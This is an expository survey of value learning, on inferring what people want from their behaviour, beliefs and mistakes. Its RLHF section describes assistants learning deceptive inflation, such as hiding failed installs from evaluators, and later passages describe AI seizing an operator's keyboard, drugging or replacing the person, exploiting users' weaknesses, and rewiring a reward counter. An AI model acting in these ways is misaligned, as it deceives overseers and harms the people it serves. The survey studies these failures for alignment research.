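### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

When many hypotheses fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object.

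1. Running $p$ on $R$ produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A short instruction turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the rational one, it is "give 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else". The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the minimum.
3. Flipping two signs turns any pair $(p, R)$ into its opposite, $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ does with each reward what $p$ would do with its negative. The opposite pair yields the same policy and is about equally simple.

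Complexity depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the one-character program "0" outputs the right pair. The results therefore apply to languages that can express these basic operations briefly, as ordinary languages can. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not change the outcome.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with evidence but no proof, that the right pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. A realistic planner would have to contain the exact size of every human bias. For instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers can change how much they are willing to pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and even one person's judgements vary with the order of the questions.

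The conjecture matters less than it may seem, because even if the right pair were the simplest, its opposite would be almost as simple. An agent that split its belief evenly between $R$ and $-R$ would expect every action to have zero value.

### Assuming the wrong mistake model

In practice, a modeller has to choose a family of mistake models, which may not include the true one. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate what can happen in that case with a simulated student who has nine days to write a paper. Working lowers her reward by 1, and finishing brings a reward of unknown size. She puts off the work until the last day, then writes the paper.

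A rational student would start on day one or not at all, since waiting gains nothing. After six days of delay, a model that allows only for random noise therefore assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finally writes it, that model treats the whole episode as noise, and its estimate of how much she cares ends up only slightly higher than it began. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

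Procrastination is a known bias, so a careful modeller can include it in a model of someone's behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans describe a harder case, a smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everybody, perhaps because he is in denial about his health or sure that he would relapse. Even testing the hypothesis that he values smoking in many imagined circumstances would not show that it is false. People who reject it are relying on what they know about addiction.

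### The person's own picture of the world

A false belief about ice is a different kind of mistake from a bad habit, because a fact can correct it. It therefore makes sense to take beliefs out of the planner and treat them as a third unknown. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring a goal and a history of beliefs from actions. With $\theta$ for the goal, $b$ for the beliefs, $a$ for the actions and $s$ for the states of the world, it amounts to

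$$P(\theta, b \mid a) \;\propto\; P(\theta) \sum_{s} P(s_0, b_0) \prod_{t \ge 1} P(a_t \mid \theta, b_{t-1})\,P(s_t \mid a_t, s_{t-1})\,P(b_t \mid s_t).$$

The person acts on beliefs, so $a_t$ depends on $b_{t-1}$ and not on the state itself. The last two factors represent what the observer thinks each action did and what the observer thinks a person in that state would come to believe. An observer who is wrong about the world can therefore be wrong about the goal, even with a perfect record of the actions. The paper then uses a simplified version in which people know the true state, which rules out false beliefs.

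The pond example shows how much this third unknown can matter. Suppose saving time is equally likely to be worth 5 or −5 to the woman (−5 if she likes the walk), falling through the ice has a value of −100, and she chooses by the Boltzmann rule with $\alpha = 0.5$. Suppose first that the learner assumes she knows the ice is safe. Crossing in summer is then evidence that she wants to save time, and going round in winter is equally strong evidence that she does not, so the learner still assigns a 50 per cent probability to her wanting to save time.

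Now suppose the learner knows that she gives the ice a one in ten chance of breaking. Even if she wants to save time, she expects crossing in winter to be worth $0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 100 = -5.5$. She would therefore almost certainly go round whether or not she wants to save time, so that choice tells the learner almost nothing about her goal. The learner has to rely mainly on the summer crossing, which makes it 92 per cent confident that she wants to save time.

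But how could a learner find out what she believes? Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, proposed watching people do tasks whose rewards the learner already knows. If the goal is no mystery, odd behaviour must come from somewhere else, and they attribute it to beliefs about the dynamics. In their model, the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with action values

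$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big],$$

where $T$ is what the person expects to happen, $V$ is the value of the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The method finds the $T$ that makes the observed actions most likely, and then uses it to infer rewards in new tasks.

The method needs several known tasks with different goals, because any behaviour looks optimal for someone who believes that every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues also assume that the person expects only outcomes that some action could really bring about. This assumption uses the learner's world model as a guide to the person's, so it helps only if the two are similar.

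In a simulated grid world, a standard method that assumed the person's beliefs were true failed to learn the reward. The same method recovered the reward accurately when it used the inferred beliefs instead. Estimating the reward and the beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first. One would expect this from the theorem, since a joint method can offset an error in one with an error in the other.

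Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. People played as though gravity were weaker than it was, and the method inferred a slower version of the game's physics. The researchers used this version to replace each key press with the action that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. Players crashed less and landed successfully more often, and their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. However, the assistance also slowed the craft by 30 per cent, which might make landing easier whatever the players believed. The study is therefore better evidence that the inferred beliefs are useful than that the players held them.

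Beliefs also change with experience. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulates people who are still learning how their environment works. In the simplest case, one button usually gives an apple and another usually gives a banana. If the outcome is random instead, someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so their choice reveals nothing about their tastes. But a novice who gets an apple from one button and presses it again reveals a taste for apples, which an observer can infer only by knowing that the person is a novice. In a grid world with 25 possible rewards, an observer who treated a learner as an expert assigned the true reward a probability barely above the 4 per cent expected by chance.

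A person's mistakes can help an observer work out what that person wants, but they are misleading if the observer doesn't understand them. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whatever they want. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to head for the larger reward, which shows the observer where that reward is.

### Changing what people believe

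False beliefs plausibly distort feedback, but until recently nobody had tested this experimentally for tasks that involve a series of decisions. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 211 people were asked to help plan a route for Elfie the Elf. Elfie had to cross a grid of 72 squares, with 12 to 25 holes, to reach a cookie. The goal stayed the same throughout, and participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so nothing that happened in the game could correct their beliefs.

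The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a landscape of dry grass or one of ice and snow. After some baseline measurements, they gave participants new information, also assigned at random. Half read that the ground was stable and the edges safe, and the others read that the tiles were very slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Everyone then rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a path along the edge.

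Participants gave feedback by choosing between two plans, dragging points to correct a plan, and placing obstacles to interrupt one. For each kind of feedback, the researchers scored how closely the resulting paths matched the best paths for slippery ground rather than stable ground.

| | Grassy landscape | Icy landscape |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the "safe" text on rated danger | −1.33 | −0.92 |
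| Change in feedback for each unit of rated danger | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Effect of the text on feedback by way of rated danger | −0.59 (−0.92 to −0.29) | −0.33 (−0.55 to −0.15) |
| Remaining effect of the text on feedback | −0.48 | −0.66 |

The figures are in standard deviations, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets, and negative numbers mean less caution. People who read that the ground was safe gave feedback that favoured bolder routes, although the cookie was just as desirable and the holes just as bad. A learner that assumed everyone knew the true dynamics would have to attribute this difference to what people wanted.

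Rated danger accounts for a little over half of the text's total effect in the grassy landscape and about a third in the icy one. The rest may come from beliefs that one question about slipping does not capture. It may also come from people doing what they thought the text was telling them to do, although the researchers tried to discourage this by describing the ground without recommending a route. Because the researchers assigned the text at random, differences in how cautious people are do not bias the estimate of its total effect. They could still bias the shares attributed to rated danger, since more cautious people may have both rated the edge as riskier and preferred longer routes.

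Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections, for example, is unlikely to remove the problem. Most participants were students at one university, and the two texts described opposite extremes, whereas real misconceptions are often subtler. A person who watches an agent succeed may revise a misconception, but someone who thinks a shortcut is deadly may never let the agent try it.

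### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People can also judge wrongly because they don't know what the agent did. This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, in which people compare pieces of behaviour and the system learns a reward that explains their choices. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses an evaluator who sees observations $\vec{o}$ and forms a belief $B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})$ about the sequence of states that produced them. The evaluator compares observation sequences by their expected return under that belief and chooses between them with Boltzmann noise. If the learner assumes that the evaluator saw everything, it learns how good each history looks to the evaluator, which can differ from how good the history is.

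Suppose an assistant is installing graphics software and can suppress error messages. A user who finds no message in the log may suspect a hidden failure or may assume that the assistant never attempted the step. If the user isn't suspicious enough, the assistant gets the best feedback by suppressing errors. Now suppose instead that a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the user is too suspicious, the assistant gets better feedback by printing a long log that the user would rather not read. Whether the assistant learns to hide its failures or over-explain its successes therefore depends on what the user believes, even if what the user wants stays the same.

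Lang and colleagues prove that something of this kind must happen. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average return of a policy and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average return as it looks to the evaluator. Let $\overline{E}^+$ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates, and $\overline{E}^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \overline{E}^+(\pi) - \overline{E}^-(\pi).$$

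A policy that looks best but isn't has a higher apparent return $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower true return $J$ than a policy that is best but doesn't look it. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy increases overestimation to look better, and *overjustification* when it reduces underestimation at the expense of true return. The theorem requires that each state always produces the same observation, though different states may share an observation.

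If the learner knows $B$, it can attribute the feedback to what the evaluator thought had happened. This is sometimes enough. The feedback determines the return function $G$, up to an added constant, exactly when

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma = \{0\}.$$

The set $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ contains every return function that some reward function could produce, and $\ker \mathbf{B}$ contains the changes to returns that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator observes. A change that belongs to both sets would not affect the feedback.

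The example with the long log meets this condition, but the graphics example does not, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The feedback therefore determines only an average of the rewards for the two cases, and a learner could give success with suppressed errors an arbitrarily high reward. In four simulated tests based on these examples, a standard learner never found the best policy, while a learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, once by luck.

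Lang and colleagues also prove that when the condition holds, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. But nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every possible history of a computer system. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security hole. Each history has true feature strengths, which may differ from the strengths the evaluator believes it has. The true return is the sum of the true strengths, weighted by how much the evaluator cares about each feature, and the evaluator's rating is the same weighted sum of the believed strengths.

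The learner can recover the return if every possible history's true feature strengths are a weighted combination of the strengths the evaluator perceived in the examples. In one illustration, a child rates four stories at −3, 1, 0 and 4. From these ratings and the stories' features, the learner can calculate that the child values rule-breaking at −2, non-linear storytelling at 2, scariness at 1 and moral lessons at −1.

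If an evaluator never notices a security hole in any of the code they rate, their ratings contain no information about how they feel about security holes, and a reward function that assigns positive value to security holes fits the ratings perfectly. Adding one example where the evaluator spots a hole solves this, even if they still miss the original one. This works only because the learner knows what the evaluator missed, so the learner has to understand the code more accurately than the evaluator does. Lang and Forré suggest that large pretrained models might supply the features and the beliefs. They also show that the learner's belief model need not match the real one exactly, as long as it can represent everything the real one can.

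### Mistaking means for ends

A person with full information and no false beliefs can still mislead a learner, because people choose things for their consequences. Someone who orders vegetables instead of ice cream may love vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that common methods of reward learning fail to distinguish the reward of a state from its value, which is the future reward the person expects from it.

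RLHF usually assumes that people judge a short clip of behaviour by adding up the rewards within it. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also count the value of the clip's final state. They prove that if the clips show single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward mixes reward and value.

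A small example shows how much harm this can do. An agent moves between three states: a common state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1 and a goal with reward $M$. It can stay on the stepping stone indefinitely. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state and must wait a long time before it can reach the stepping stone again.

Let $M = 100$, and let the wait last 100 steps on average. Going round the cycle takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is right except that it gives the stepping stone 5, because being there is a good sign. Under the learned reward, the cycle earns about 1.03 per step and staying on the stepping stone earns 5, so the agent stays. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing between reward and value, however slight, leads to this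 result if $M$ is large enough and the wait is long enough.

Something similar happened in an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave for future work the question of how often the same conditions arise elsewhere.

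The value a person places on a state depends on what they want and on where they think the state leads. A learner that mistakes this value for reward therefore includes the person's beliefs about the world in its account of what they want. If those beliefs were wrong, or the world changes, the agent will keep pursuing states that don't lead to what the person wants.

### What could settle the question

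People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would be sufficient to separate wants from mistakes.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples of the assumptions needed to separate what people want from what they get wrong. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. Because learning values requires such assumptions, it must be at least semi-supervised, with the assumptions serving as labelled examples. A complete list would be far too long to write by hand.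 Many of these assumptions concern the world as well as the person. An agent can't apply the one about anger unless its world model can identify faces, shouting and insults.

Any method that learns where people go wrong also learns how to exploit them, so even a good model of human mistakes carries risks. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a service that recommends one video a day, with the goal of getting users to watch to the end. A system given both the users' preferences and their weaknesses succeeded 77 per cent of the time, but left users worse off than if they had done something else. One that always chose the video the user would most enjoy succeeded only 46 per cent of the time, but left users better off. Among the systems with partial information, the one given only users' weaknesses did more harm at first than the one given only their preferences.

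A second approach is to learn the biases from data instead of listing them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a differentiable planner, a program that imitates planning and can be adjusted to fit behaviour. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But replacing exact planning with an approximation lost more accuracy than learning the planner gained, and they concluded that agents would need a middle ground between learning biases and assuming them for the foreseeable future.

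Because of the theorem, any such method must begin with a nearly rational planner or train on tasks where somebody has already said what the person wants. It also needs an accurate model of the world's dynamics. An agent that wrongly thinks the ice is thin will conclude that people who happily cross it are reckless.

The learner could instead ask people what they want, which would quickly settle the pond example. Asking helps most with beliefs, since the woman can say that she thinks the ice is thin. But speech is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it, and a fully anti-rational person would say the opposite of what they wanted. The learner has to assume that people are mostly honest, that they know what they want and believe, and that their words refer to the same things in its world model as in theirs. Gorman and Armstrong note that people often do not say what they really want.

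The theorem covers only what people do, so evidence about how they reach their decisions could distinguish between explanations that fit their behavior equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who has a very strong hand and calls the bet of a very confident opponent. She may want the money, or she may be in love with her opponent and want to lose to him, and in this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half, she wants the money. If she estimates that chance from her opponent's manner and calls when it is below half, she wants to lose.

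This works only if the variable named "cards" stands for the cards. In a program, the programmer's labels suggest which variable does, but a brain has no labels. An agent reading a brain would need a theory of how the brain's physical states correspond to things in the world, and it would first have to work out which part of the world is the person.

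## Finding the human in a physical world

Every method described so far starts from a record of what a person did. But a camera registers only light and a microphone only changes in pressure, so something else has to identify the human actions in that data to produce the record.

The researcher Michael Cohen raised this difficulty in a short proposal for inverse reinforcement learning in general environments. The usual algorithms assume a finite set of states and often don't specify how to turn raw observations into a record of actions. An agent that learned people's goals from the real world would have to handle any kind of environment, identify the person's actions, and know what else the person could have done. For example, staying in a locked room reveals nothing about whether a person likes it there, but an agent that wrongly believes the person could leave will conclude that they do.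 Cohen worried that an add-on for spotting human actions in video could jeopardise the whole approach, even though inverse reinforcement learning can look as if it needs only that and a better learning algorithm.

Could the agent learn the add-on too? Let $x_t$ be everything the agent observes at time $t$, and let $g$ be a rule that splits it into a human action $a_t$ and the rest, $r_t$. The agent might try many rules and keep the one that makes the human actions easiest to predict. That fails at once, because the rule "the human never does anything" makes them perfectly predictable. So the agent has to predict the rest as well:

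$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = P(a_t \mid x_{<t})\,P(r_t \mid x_{<t}, a_t).$$

The human model supplies the first factor and the world model supplies the second. This equation is true for every rule $g$. Changing the rule moves events from one factor to the other, but the product stays the same if both models are flexible enough. We therefore cannot choose the rule by how well it predicts, much as we cannot choose the mistake model from behaviour alone.

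### The keyboard and the cat

Wentworth's essay *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* begins with an AI that communicates with its operator through a screen and keyboard, and infers what the operator wants from the keyboard input. The AI might seize control of the keyboard, on purpose or by accident. A cat might occasionally walk across it. If programmers add a filter to remove the cat's input, the filter might also remove some confusing but important messages from the operator.

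An example with invented numbers shows how the filter goes wrong. Suppose one message in twenty comes from the cat, and the operator types an unfamiliar part number. The agent's human model gives that string a probability of one in a billion, and its cat model gives it one in ten million. The odds that the cat typed it are $0.05 \times 10^{-7}$ to $0.95 \times 10^{-9}$, so the agent is 84 per cent confident that the part number came from the cat. The agent needs a human model to decide which events to attribute to the human, but it was going to learn that model from those same events.

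Still, there is a fact about who pressed the keys, and a camera above the desk could record it, so uncertainty is the right response to that question. Wentworth claims that the general case is different because nothing in the world corresponds exactly to the human's output channel. Suppose the operator's software suggests the end of a sentence and the operator accepts it without reading it closely. The agent could know the position of every finger and the state of every circuit and still have to decide how much of the sentence to count as the operator's.

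An agent that is uncertain about the channel would average over the candidate rules:

$$P(\theta \mid x) = \sum_g P(g \mid x)\,P(\theta \mid x, g).$$

This works if one of the rules is right and the evidence favours it. If none is right, $P(g \mid x)$ is no longer the chance that a rule is correct, and more data does not help. The weights stay at their prior values if the models are flexible. If the models are restricted, the weights move to whichever wrong rule makes prediction easiest, as with the learner who must choose between two false hypotheses about a fair coin.

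One commenter on the essay disputes the diagnosis, arguing that you can always create a channel, but not one that nobody can tamper with. This makes the problem sound more like engineering, and keeping cats off a keyboard probably is an engineering problem. But locking the keyboard does not prevent tampering with the person who types.

### The person altered or replaced

Suppose instead that the designers define the human with a neural network that recognises people in images. An AI could then drug the person without changing how they look, or replace them with somebody else the network accepts. Either would still count as the "human" under this definition, so the AI would go on learning from them.

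An appendix to *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* gives a formal version of the altered person. Every state has an extra marker, 0 or 1. With the marker at 0, the person behaves as usual and is perfectly rational for a reward $R$. With the marker at 1, the agent has overridden the person, by drugs or brain surgery for instance, and the person now does whatever maximises another reward, $R^a$, which the agent chose. Three explanations fit all of this behaviour:

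| Rationality after the override | Reward | Verdict on the override |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | $R$ before, $R^a$ after | The person wants what they now pursue |
| Gone | $R$ before, $R^a$ after | By coincidence, the person still gets what they want |
| Gone | $R$ throughout | The agent has forced the person to act against their wants |

Most people would choose the last explanation. If it is right, the agent causes the person's movements after surgery, and those movements no longer reflect the person's choices. But a video of them would look the same under all three explanations.

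A list of forbidden chemicals would not settle which of people's decisions to ignore. Ignoring everything they decide while drunk would be a mistake because, as Wentworth points out, people often drink in order to lower their inhibitions. While sober, they wanted to make some decisions drunk, such as those at a party, but not others, such as those at a solicitor's office.

### Moving the boundary

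The boundary can also move inside the head. The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that helps to regulate hunger, thirst and body temperature. A model could count the hypothalamus as the human and treat the rest of the brain as noise. Suppose someone who has resolved to lose weight refuses cake at lunch and eats it at midnight:

| What counts as the human | Refusing the cake | Eating the cake | What would help |
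|---|---|---|---|
| The whole person | A choice | A mistake | Keep cake out of the house |
| The hypothalamus | Interference from outside | A success | Weaken the resolution |
| The brain without the hypothalamus | A choice | Interference from outside | Suppress the hunger |

All three models can predict the same meals. Eating the midnight cake is a mistake if hunger is part of the person, but if hunger lies outside the person, eating the cake is something the environment caused, like getting wet in the rain. Enlarging the boundary again makes eating the cake a mistake again. The choice of boundary determines what the mistake model and the world model each have to explain, so the two models depend on each other even before the agent has asked about any particular fact.

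Knowing the whole mechanism would not settle where to draw the line. Armstrong's essay *Learning human preferences* distinguishes black-box knowledge of an agent (what it does in every situation), white-box knowledge (the algorithm that produces the behaviour) and structured white-box knowledge, which adds labels such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector" to the parts of the algorithm. Favouring simplicity helps a great deal in inferring the algorithm from behaviour, but not in labelling its parts. If beliefs and preferences both feed into the action selector, you can swap their labels and the diagram looks the same. You can also reduce both to conduits and move everything else into the action selector. The result is almost the fixed planner from the pond example, and it is again simpler than a sensible labelling.

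Armstrong again proposes adding assumptions, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs and that sudden changes in preferences tend to accompany personal crises. He leaves open whether a few such assumptions would be enough, or whether beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even extensive examples could not separate them. A commenter suggests that preferences may be something onlookers calculate from many parts of the algorithm, rather than a part of it.

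Charlie Steiner defends a view of this kind in *Humans aren't agents*. A thermostat turns on the furnace when its sensor is colder than the set point, so we might describe it as wanting the house to be at that temperature. But if someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, the thermostat does nothing about it, so it acts as if it wanted only the downstairs to be warm. We could revise the description until it covers every case, but it would end up as something like "wants to raise the output when one voltage is lower than another", where "wants" adds nothing to the physics. Steiner thinks people are similar. In our ancestors' environment he would act like someone who wants fresh fruit, near a bag of Doritos like someone who wants tasty food, and with heroin in his brain like someone who wants heroin. The last case is easiest to predict from anatomy and chemistry. He thinks that none of these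 levels of description contains his true values.

One reply in the comments is that some descriptions make prediction much easier than others. You can predict that Garry Kasparov will beat a random opponent at chess, without foreseeing a single move, by assuming that he wants to win. A mechanical model would need vastly more computation to make the same prediction. This is a good reason to expect a capable agent to model people as wanting things, but a weaker reason to expect it to draw the boundary where people would, because describing the hypothalamus as wanting a body temperature of 37 degrees also makes prediction easier. Steiner concludes that an agent may have to learn from people how they model one another.

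### Are a person's intentions inside the person?

Alex Flint asks whether any such boundary contains what the agent is looking for. In his example, you want to build an AI to look after a rainforest and everything living in it, including people. You don't know what it would mean for the whole place to flourish, so you plan to let the AI find out by studying some part of it. If you proposed studying one person's toe, anyone would object that the answer isn't there, however sophisticated the method. Flint then asks whether the answer is in a rabbit, or in a human brain. If it is in an adult's brain, is it also in a child's, in an embryo, or in a strand of DNA from which one could in principle simulate the adult?

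The simulation would need an environment, and Flint thinks much of the information lies there. His own intentions have developed through encounters with the world, and he doubts that examining his younger self would have revealed them. He calls this introspective conjecture. A reader responded that a sufficiently advanced AI might infer a lot even from a toe, and that the danger is therefore that it would find too many candidate values. Another described living in an absent friend's room and learning how the friend thought from the way he had organised it.

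How much this matters depends on the job. A robot choosing between two delivery addresses can ask the customer. But for a system with power over the distant future, what people want now may be a poor guide to what they would come to want, and even an exact scan of their brains would leave out experiences they haven't had yet.

### The pointers problem

Even if the agent has found the person and knows exactly what goes on in their head, it still has to connect what they value to something in the world. People care about friends, forests and fair deals, which are objects in their own models of the world. Wentworth observes that they generally have no preferences about the quantum fields that make up the world. The pointers problem is the difficulty of connecting the objects in a person's model to anything in another model.

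In symbols, let $z$ stand for the latent variables in the person's model and $u(z)$ for how much the person values them. The person judges an action $a$ by

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_H}[u(z) \mid a],$$

where $P_H$ is the person's own model. The agent has a different model, $P_A$, with different variables $y$. To evaluate $u$, it needs a translation from $y$ to $z$, and nothing guarantees that one exists.

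Suppose a customer pays an agent to keep miasma, the foul air that many nineteenth-century doctors blamed for cholera, out of the house. The agent's model contains smells and bacteria but no miasma. The agent could remove the smell, which might leave the cholera, or remove the bacteria, which might leave the smell and make the customer think the work is unfinished. In the customer's model, the smell and the disease always went together, so the customer's choices never had to distinguish them. The agent might conclude that the customer really wants health, and here that seems right. But "health" is also a variable in the customer's model, and the agent has to translate that too.

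No setting of the agent's variables expresses what the customer believes. In the pond example, by contrast, the woman and the agent both have a variable for the thickness of the ice, and she has the wrong value for it. A learner that represents human beliefs within its own world model, as some of the methods in the previous section do, would have to distort the customer's beliefs to fit.

The agent's model of the world may also change. Physicists once thought the world was classical, and human values did not disappear when it turned out to be quantum. An agent that had defined "friend" in terms of some pattern in its old physics would need a way to find friends in the new one.

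### Testing for agents from outside

Two research groups have tried to use a procedure, rather than intuition, to decide what counts as an agent. Laurent Orseau and colleagues compare describing a system as a *device*, which maps inputs directly to outputs, with describing it as an *agent*, which consists of a goal and a planner that pursues it.

The input to the test is a record of the system's observations $o$ and actions $a$. Each device $d$ has a prior weight $w_d$ and gives the actions a probability $d(a \mid o)$. Each goal $u$ has a weight $w_u$, and the planner turns it into a policy $\pi_u$. If the two kinds of system are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

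$$P(\text{agent} \mid a, o) = \frac{\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(a \mid o)}{\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(a \mid o) + \sum_d w_d\,d(a \mid o)}.$$

The method outputs this probability and a distribution over goals. Orseau and colleagues illustrated it with the paths of an object in a small grid world.

As a rough example, suppose an object takes ten steps by the shortest route to one of 100 squares. If each square has a weight of 0.01 as a possible goal, and an agent takes the right step with probability 0.9, then that goal alone contributes $0.01 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.0035$ to the probability of the path if the object is an agent. If the only alternative is a device that moves at random in four directions, the path has probability $0.25^{10}$, or about one in a million, so the odds are more than 3,000 to 1 for an agent. But if the path runs straight east and the alternatives also include a device that usually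 moves east, the path is not much evidence either way. A detour round a wall would be better evidence.

The test takes the system's boundary as given, since somebody has already decided which events are the system's observations and which are its actions. Running the test on many candidate boundaries would not settle which one to use, because the whole person, the hypothalamus and the household might all pass, and a high probability of being an agent does not make something the agent to serve. The test also assumes a particular planner, so someone who predictably defeats their own aims may look more like a device or like an agent with different aims.

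Zachary Kenton and colleagues rely on intervention instead of observation. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Their method takes a list of variables and the results of experiments on them. The experimenter can change both the variables and their *mechanisms*, the rules by which each variable depends on its causes.

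As an example, a mouse on ice can step left or right, and there is cheese on the right. The variables are the mouse's step, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese.

1. Change one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and record which mechanisms respond. If the ice changes so that a step to the left carries the mouse to the right, a mouse that has learned about the ice will start to step left. A ball rolling down a slope would not adapt in this way.
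2. Cut a variable off from its later effects and check whether the response to its mechanism persists. The mouse still responds to where the cheese is even if getting it leads to nothing further, so it treats cheese as an end and position only as a means.
3. Label the variables that adapt as decisions and those they adapt to for their own sake as utilities, and group them into agents.

The output is a diagram that marks each agent's decisions and goals. This improves on watching behaviour in one setting, especially because it separates means from ends. In the cake example, an experimenter could ask whether the person would still refuse cake at lunch if eating it had no effect on weight.

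But the ambiguity between a goal and its opposite remains, since a perfectly anti-rational mouse that hated cheese would produce the same diagram. The experimenter also sets the boundary between the mouse and its world by choosing the variables, because "the mouse's step" already picks out one of the countless physical changes in and around the mouse as its output. The result also depends on how long the experimenter waits, because a mouse that has never encountered the new ice has had no chance to adapt. And an AI would have to experiment on its users' lives to apply this method to them.

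A formal model can let the boundary between an agent and its world move without explaining where that boundary comes from. Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, describes worlds that can alter an agent's sensors, actuators and learning algorithm. In the standard model of an agent with partial information, a robot that picks up a camera has to jump to a separate copy of the state space where its observations are richer. In Miles's model, the camera becomes one of the robot's sensors. But the designer still specifies which sensors, actuators and "brain" make up each agent, and the rules of the world assign a reward function to every new agent. Miles considers treating everything as matter that follows physical laws, but decides that a model without agents would have little to offer. Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesian physicalism, which are more abstract, are attempts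 to derive such boundaries or to locate programs within physics.

### Whether common sense is enough

Rohin Shah agrees that many problems in value learning arise because people are embedded in the world, and that any formal account of human values would benefit from a better understanding of embeddedness. But he does not think anyone needs such an account. People handle cats on keyboards without a theory of output channels, and Shah expects machine learning systems to acquire the same common sense because it helps with prediction. For example, someone who hears "they gave me a million packets of hot sauce" will estimate the number of packets much better by not taking the sentence literally.

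In the discussion under *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, Wentworth replied that common sense doesn't help an agent whose objective refers to the keyboard, because the agent may understand that the cat is typing and have no reason to care. Shah answered that designers should not give an agent such an objective. They could train it on examples of instructions and approved actions, and the most natural policy that fits the examples might be to predict what a real person would think of an action. Wentworth objected that the policy that predicted most accurately would instead model the room, the keyboard and whatever gets typed, and would reproduce every fault in how the designers collected the data.

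Shah agreed that this is true of the most accurate policy. He expects training to find the policy that works out what a person wants, because that takes much less computation than simulating a room, but he called this an empirical prediction that might fail for arbitrarily powerful systems. Cohen argues that this limiting case matters in general because a competent agent's world model must come close to the ideal Bayesian one, so faults in the ideal version will probably reappear in real systems, where they are harder to spot. Shah doubts that real systems will resemble the ideal, or that goals, world model and planning are the right parts to divide an agent into.

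The miasma example suggests a limit to Shah's position, because common sense is most reliable where people already agree on what the words refer to. His prediction can still be tested in ordinary cases. Designers could give a trained system approval that came from a cat, a script or the system's own output rather than a person, and check whether the system treats it as a person's approval.

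## When the agent's actions change the person it learns from

An agent that has correctly identified the person it serves can still change that person, and so change what it will later learn about them. Researchers first studied a simpler version of this problem, in which the agent interferes with its own reward.

### Judging plans by the present utility function

Suppose a cleaning robot gets its reward from a box that counts clean rooms, and the robot could rewire the box to show a million. If the robot is trying to maximise the number it will receive, rewiring is its best plan. Daniel Dewey proposed a different design, the observation-utility maximizer, in *Learning What to Value* (2011). It uses its current utility function to score the predicted outcome of each plan. Rewiring the box cleans no rooms, so that plan scores zero. Demski and Garrabrant remark that a reward maximiser will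 keep working against each new defence its designers try, but that an observation-utility maximizer doesn't have this problem.

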